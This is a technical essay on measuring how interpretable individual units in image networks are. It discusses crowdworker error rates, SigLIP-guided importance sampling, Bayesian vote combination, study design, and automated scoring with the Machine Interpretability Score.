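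The researchers chose categories that seemed relatively unambiguous and admitted only workers with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. But workers spent only about 15 seconds on a task, or one second per photograph. Some of the 23% may also come from errors in ImageNet's labels. When three of the researchers rated some of the images, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.774, compared with 0.395 for the workers.

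A kappa of 0.395 is higher than expected from the error rate. People who are each right on 77% of images would have a kappa of at most 0.29 if their errors were independent, equally likely on every image and equally likely in either direction. Workers probably made some of their errors on the same images, although errors mostly in one direction would also raise kappa.

*Beyond Top Activations* also includes a model in which each image has its own error rate. In the best-fitting version, the error rates average 23% with a standard deviation of about 20 points, and about one image in eight has an error rate above 50%. Asking more people about such an image only makes a wrong verdict more likely. Using this model to combine the workers' answers did not improve the results, so the model may not describe individual images well.

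This test used whole categories as concepts, and the researchers did not measure how the error rate varies with the size of the thing workers had to find. At one second per photograph, the rate could well be higher for an eye than for a lizard that fills the frame.

### When the feature is rare

Errors matter most when few images contain the feature. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain it. A single worker with a 23% error rate would correctly mark 77 of those as "present", but would also mark 2,277 of the other 9,900. Only about 3% of the "present" marks would be right.

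| Error rate per person | One person | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3% | 6% | 22% |
| 13% | 6% | 17% | 77% |
| 6% | 14% | 49% | 99% |

The table shows the share of "present" verdicts that are right when 1% of images contain the feature and people err independently. Three careful people give more reliable verdicts than nine hurried ones. The last row roughly matches the agreement among the researchers, which independent error rates of up to 6% could produce.

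The first row is probably too pessimistic for ordinary images. If the test contained many photographs that resemble the concept, workers would make fewer false alarms on a random sample, where most photographs are obviously unrelated. But if workers tend to make the same errors, majority votes would help less than the table suggests.

### Choosing which images people judge

Judging all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one label costs about $600, and doing this for a few thousand neurons would cost around $1 million. A random sample is cheaper, but it can easily miss a rare feature. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the feature, a sample of 180 will include 0.18 of them on average.

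*Beyond Top Activations* addresses this with importance sampling, which shows people the informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The aim is to estimate the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept:

ρ = average of ā · c̄ over all images

Here ā is the image's activation minus the average activation, divided by the standard deviation, and c̄ is the same for the concept mark (1 for present, 0 for absent). An image matters for the result to the extent that ā · c̄ is far from zero. The procedure has four steps:

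1. SigLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, estimates c̄ for every image before anyone has judged it.
2. Each image gets a sampling probability proportional to the size of ā times this estimate.
3. The researchers mix these probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gets 20% of the weight.
4. People judge the sampled images, and each image counts p/q times, where p is its probability in a random sample and q its actual probability.

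Suppose SigLIP picks out 100 photographs, including all 50 that contain the feature, and they get half of the guided probability. Then about 40% of the sample, or 72 of 180 images, comes from these 100, and about 36 show the feature. Each of the 100 has a probability of about 0.004 per draw instead of the 0.00002 it would have under uniform sampling, so it is weighted by about 0.005 and its overrepresentation doesn't inflate the correlation. The uniform part gives images that SigLIP missed a chance to appear, and it keeps any image from counting more than five times.

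This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The savings depend on SigLIP, however. The researchers grouped the 2,048 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 by how well SigLIP could detect their concepts and simulated samples of 180 images:

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Relative error, random sample | Relative error, guided sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 0.271 | 0.268 |
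| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 0.408 | 0.351 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 0.513 | 0.210 |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 0.677 | 0.089 |

When SigLIP detects the concept almost perfectly, the error falls to less than a seventh. When SigLIP does little better than chance, its guidance barely reduces the error. I suspect this is often the case for small details, but the researchers did not sort the concepts by size. They also tried sampling in proportion to the square of ā, without SigLIP. This worked less well overall than SigLIP guidance but much better than random sampling, and it doesn't require a program to recognize the detail.

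### Combining several answers

A majority vote ignores how likely the concept was in the first place. Bayes' rule includes this:

P(present | answers) = L₁ · π / (L₁ · π + L₀ · (1 − π))

Here π is the prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has answered. L₁ is the probability of the answers if the concept is present, and L₀ is their probability if it is absent. With an error rate of 23%, a "yes" is 0.77/0.23 = 3.35 times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 3.35, and each "no" divides them by the same number.

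The researchers used either a prior of 5% for every image or an estimate from SigLIP. The last column shows a photograph for which SigLIP gives the concept a 50% probability.

| Three answers | Majority vote | Prior 5% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | Present | 66% | 97% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | Present | 15% | 77% |
| 1 yes, 2 no | Absent | 1.5% | 23% |
| 3 no | Absent | 0.1% | 3% |

If the prior probability that the concept is present is 1%, "yes" answers must outnumber "no" answers by four before the concept is more likely present than absent, and by six before the probability reaches 90%.

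Combining answers this way cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs from about $90,000 to $2,160. The $2,160 paid for 180 images per pair and three answers per image, at $0.004 per answer.

The best number of people per image depends on the budget, so three is not always the right choice. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, a small budget is better spent on more images with fewer answers each, and a larger one on more answers per image. Even at the chosen size, the researchers expected the estimated correlations to be off by 20% to 25%.

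### How much of the result comes from SigLIP

Using SigLIP's prior makes the combined score depend partly on a program's output, which can change the conclusions. The large study compared five automatic methods for labeling units. With SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation for the vision transformer, at 0.245, and CLIP-Dissect came next at 0.157 (p = 0.004). With the same 5% prior for every image, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

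Linear Explanations had used a SigLIP model to choose its labels, so SigLIP may have helped to grade labels that a related model had selected. That would explain some of the advantage. But Linear Explanations came first with every way of combining the answers, so only the size of its lead is in doubt.

The researchers also used the validation data to compare SigLIP alone with people. With up to about 100 human answers per pair, it was better to use SigLIP alone. Between 100 and 1,000 answers, combining the two was best, and above 1,000, human answers without SigLIP's prior were best. These thresholds come from ten neurons and ImageNet categories, which SigLIP recognizes well. If SigLIP can't recognize a small part, people should become the better choice with far fewer answers.

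### One unit or a whole network

The best way to spend a fixed number of answers depends on whether researchers want to score a network or judge a single unit. For a network's average score, the squared standard error is

SE² = σ_u² / U + σ_a² / (U · n)

U is the number of units, n the number of answers per unit, σ_u the variation in scores between units, and σ_a the variation between answers about the same unit. If U · n is fixed, the second term stays the same while the first shrinks with every additional unit, so the most efficient design is to collect one answer for each of many units.

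Colin and colleagues decided to test many features because of a pilot on 80 DINOv2 neurons, which had an average score of 0.5555. They resampled the data 200 times for each of several cheaper designs and recorded how much the average varied.

| Design | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their answers | 0.029 |
| 30 neurons, all their answers | 0.014 |
| 60 neurons, all their answers | 0.006 |
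| 80 neurons, one image, one trial | 0.038 |
| 80 neurons, one image, three trials | 0.028 |
| 80 neurons, ten images, one trial | 0.008 |

The table alone doesn't show that more features are better than more trials per feature. Complete data for 30 neurons gave a steadier average than three trials each for all 80, which by itself would favor measuring fewer neurons more thoroughly. But the first three rows treat each neuron's score as exact. They also sample from only 80 neurons, so the average necessarily varies less as the sample approaches all 80.

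The better argument for rating more neurons is that the 80 neurons are a sample of thousands, and only adding neurons can make that sample more representative. The figures in the table imply a σ_u of about 0.10 and a σ_a of about 0.34. With 300 answers, the formula then gives a standard error of 0.027 for 30 neurons with ten answers each and 0.020 for 300 neurons with one answer each, so spreading the answers over more neurons makes the estimate modestly more precise.

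When judging a single unit, only the number of answers about that unit matters. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the standard error with three answers is 23 percentage points. Telling this unit apart from one with an accuracy of 60% takes about 80 answers for each unit.

The answers about a unit should also cover several photographs. In the pilot, ten images with one trial each gave a much steadier average than one image with three trials. Since measuring agreement takes several people per image, a reasonable compromise for 80 answers might be 20 photographs with four people each.

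### Programs that take the forced-choice test

Several researchers have replaced the participants in the forced-choice task with a program that compares images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used LPIPS, which uses the responses of an image network to measure how similar two images look. The program finds the strong reference image most similar to each query image, then chooses the query with the closer match.

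They compared these choices with people's answers about ResNet-50 from the nine-network study. The AUC for predicting people's choices was highest, at 0.71 (0.5 is chance), in early layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns, and was lower in later layers.

Klindt and colleagues also scored units without any task, using the average similarity of the five images that activated each unit most strongly. This method lowers the score of units whose images look different but share something less obvious, such as a diagonal composition.

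The Machine Interpretability Score is much closer to people's results. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced it in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure whose developers fine-tuned it on human judgments of which images look alike. For each query image, the program subtracts the average similarity to the weak references from the average similarity to the strong ones:

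Δ(q) = s(q, strong references) − s(q, weak references)

The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

Here q⁺ is the strongly activating query and q⁻ is the weakly activating one. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how quickly that probability moves away from 50%. The score is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit. The researchers set α using 5% of the human-rated units and fitted nothing else to people's answers.

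Across the units in the human dataset, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. Each unit had only 30 answers, so the researchers estimate that even a perfect prediction would reach only about 0.82. For network averages, the correlation was 0.98.

They also tested predictions about new units. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 people took the usual test. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worse on random units, and worst on the low-scoring units. The correlation was 0.85, but choosing only extreme units tends to raise a correlation.

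Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimated that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

The program predicts people's accuracy almost perfectly, although it doesn't search for a decisive feature. It only measures whether a picture as a whole looks more like one set of pictures than the other. Its success doesn't prove that people answer the same way, but it supports the earlier point that they can choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to.

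### Would whole-image similarity miss an eye?

A program that compares whole images could score a unit too high or too low if the unit responds to a small feature, such as eyes. If all nine references are dog portraits, the program can match dogs by their overall content, as people can, and the unit gets a high score. If the references show a frog, a portrait, a peacock and a painted ship with eyes on its bow, the whole pictures have little in common, so the unit gets a low score, even though a patient person might notice the eyes.

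The published comparison between the Machine Interpretability Score and people doesn't separate units by the size of their decisive feature. The correlation of 0.80 only loosely limits how often the program can miss small decisive features. A ceiling of 0.82 on the correlation, with 30 answers per unit, implies that units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the program were otherwise perfect and misjudged a dozen of the 767 units by 20 percentage points, the correlation would fall from 0.82 to about 0.80, the observed value. People may also overlook the same details as the program, which would keep the correlation high.

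The closest thing to a direct test is Colin and colleagues' plausibility score. Its results for the six networks stayed stable when whole images replaced the crops, which suggests whole images are good enough for ranking networks. But whole images can hide the detail that matters for a single feature. In the stingray example, only the crops favored the description that mentioned the eyes.

Researchers could test this on the existing human dataset. They would measure the size of each unit's decisive feature with squares of different widths, as suggested for the occlusion task, and then calculate the program's score on whole images and on crops around the strongest response. If whole-image similarity misses small features that people notice, the whole-image scores should be too low for units with small decisive features, and cropping should reduce the error.
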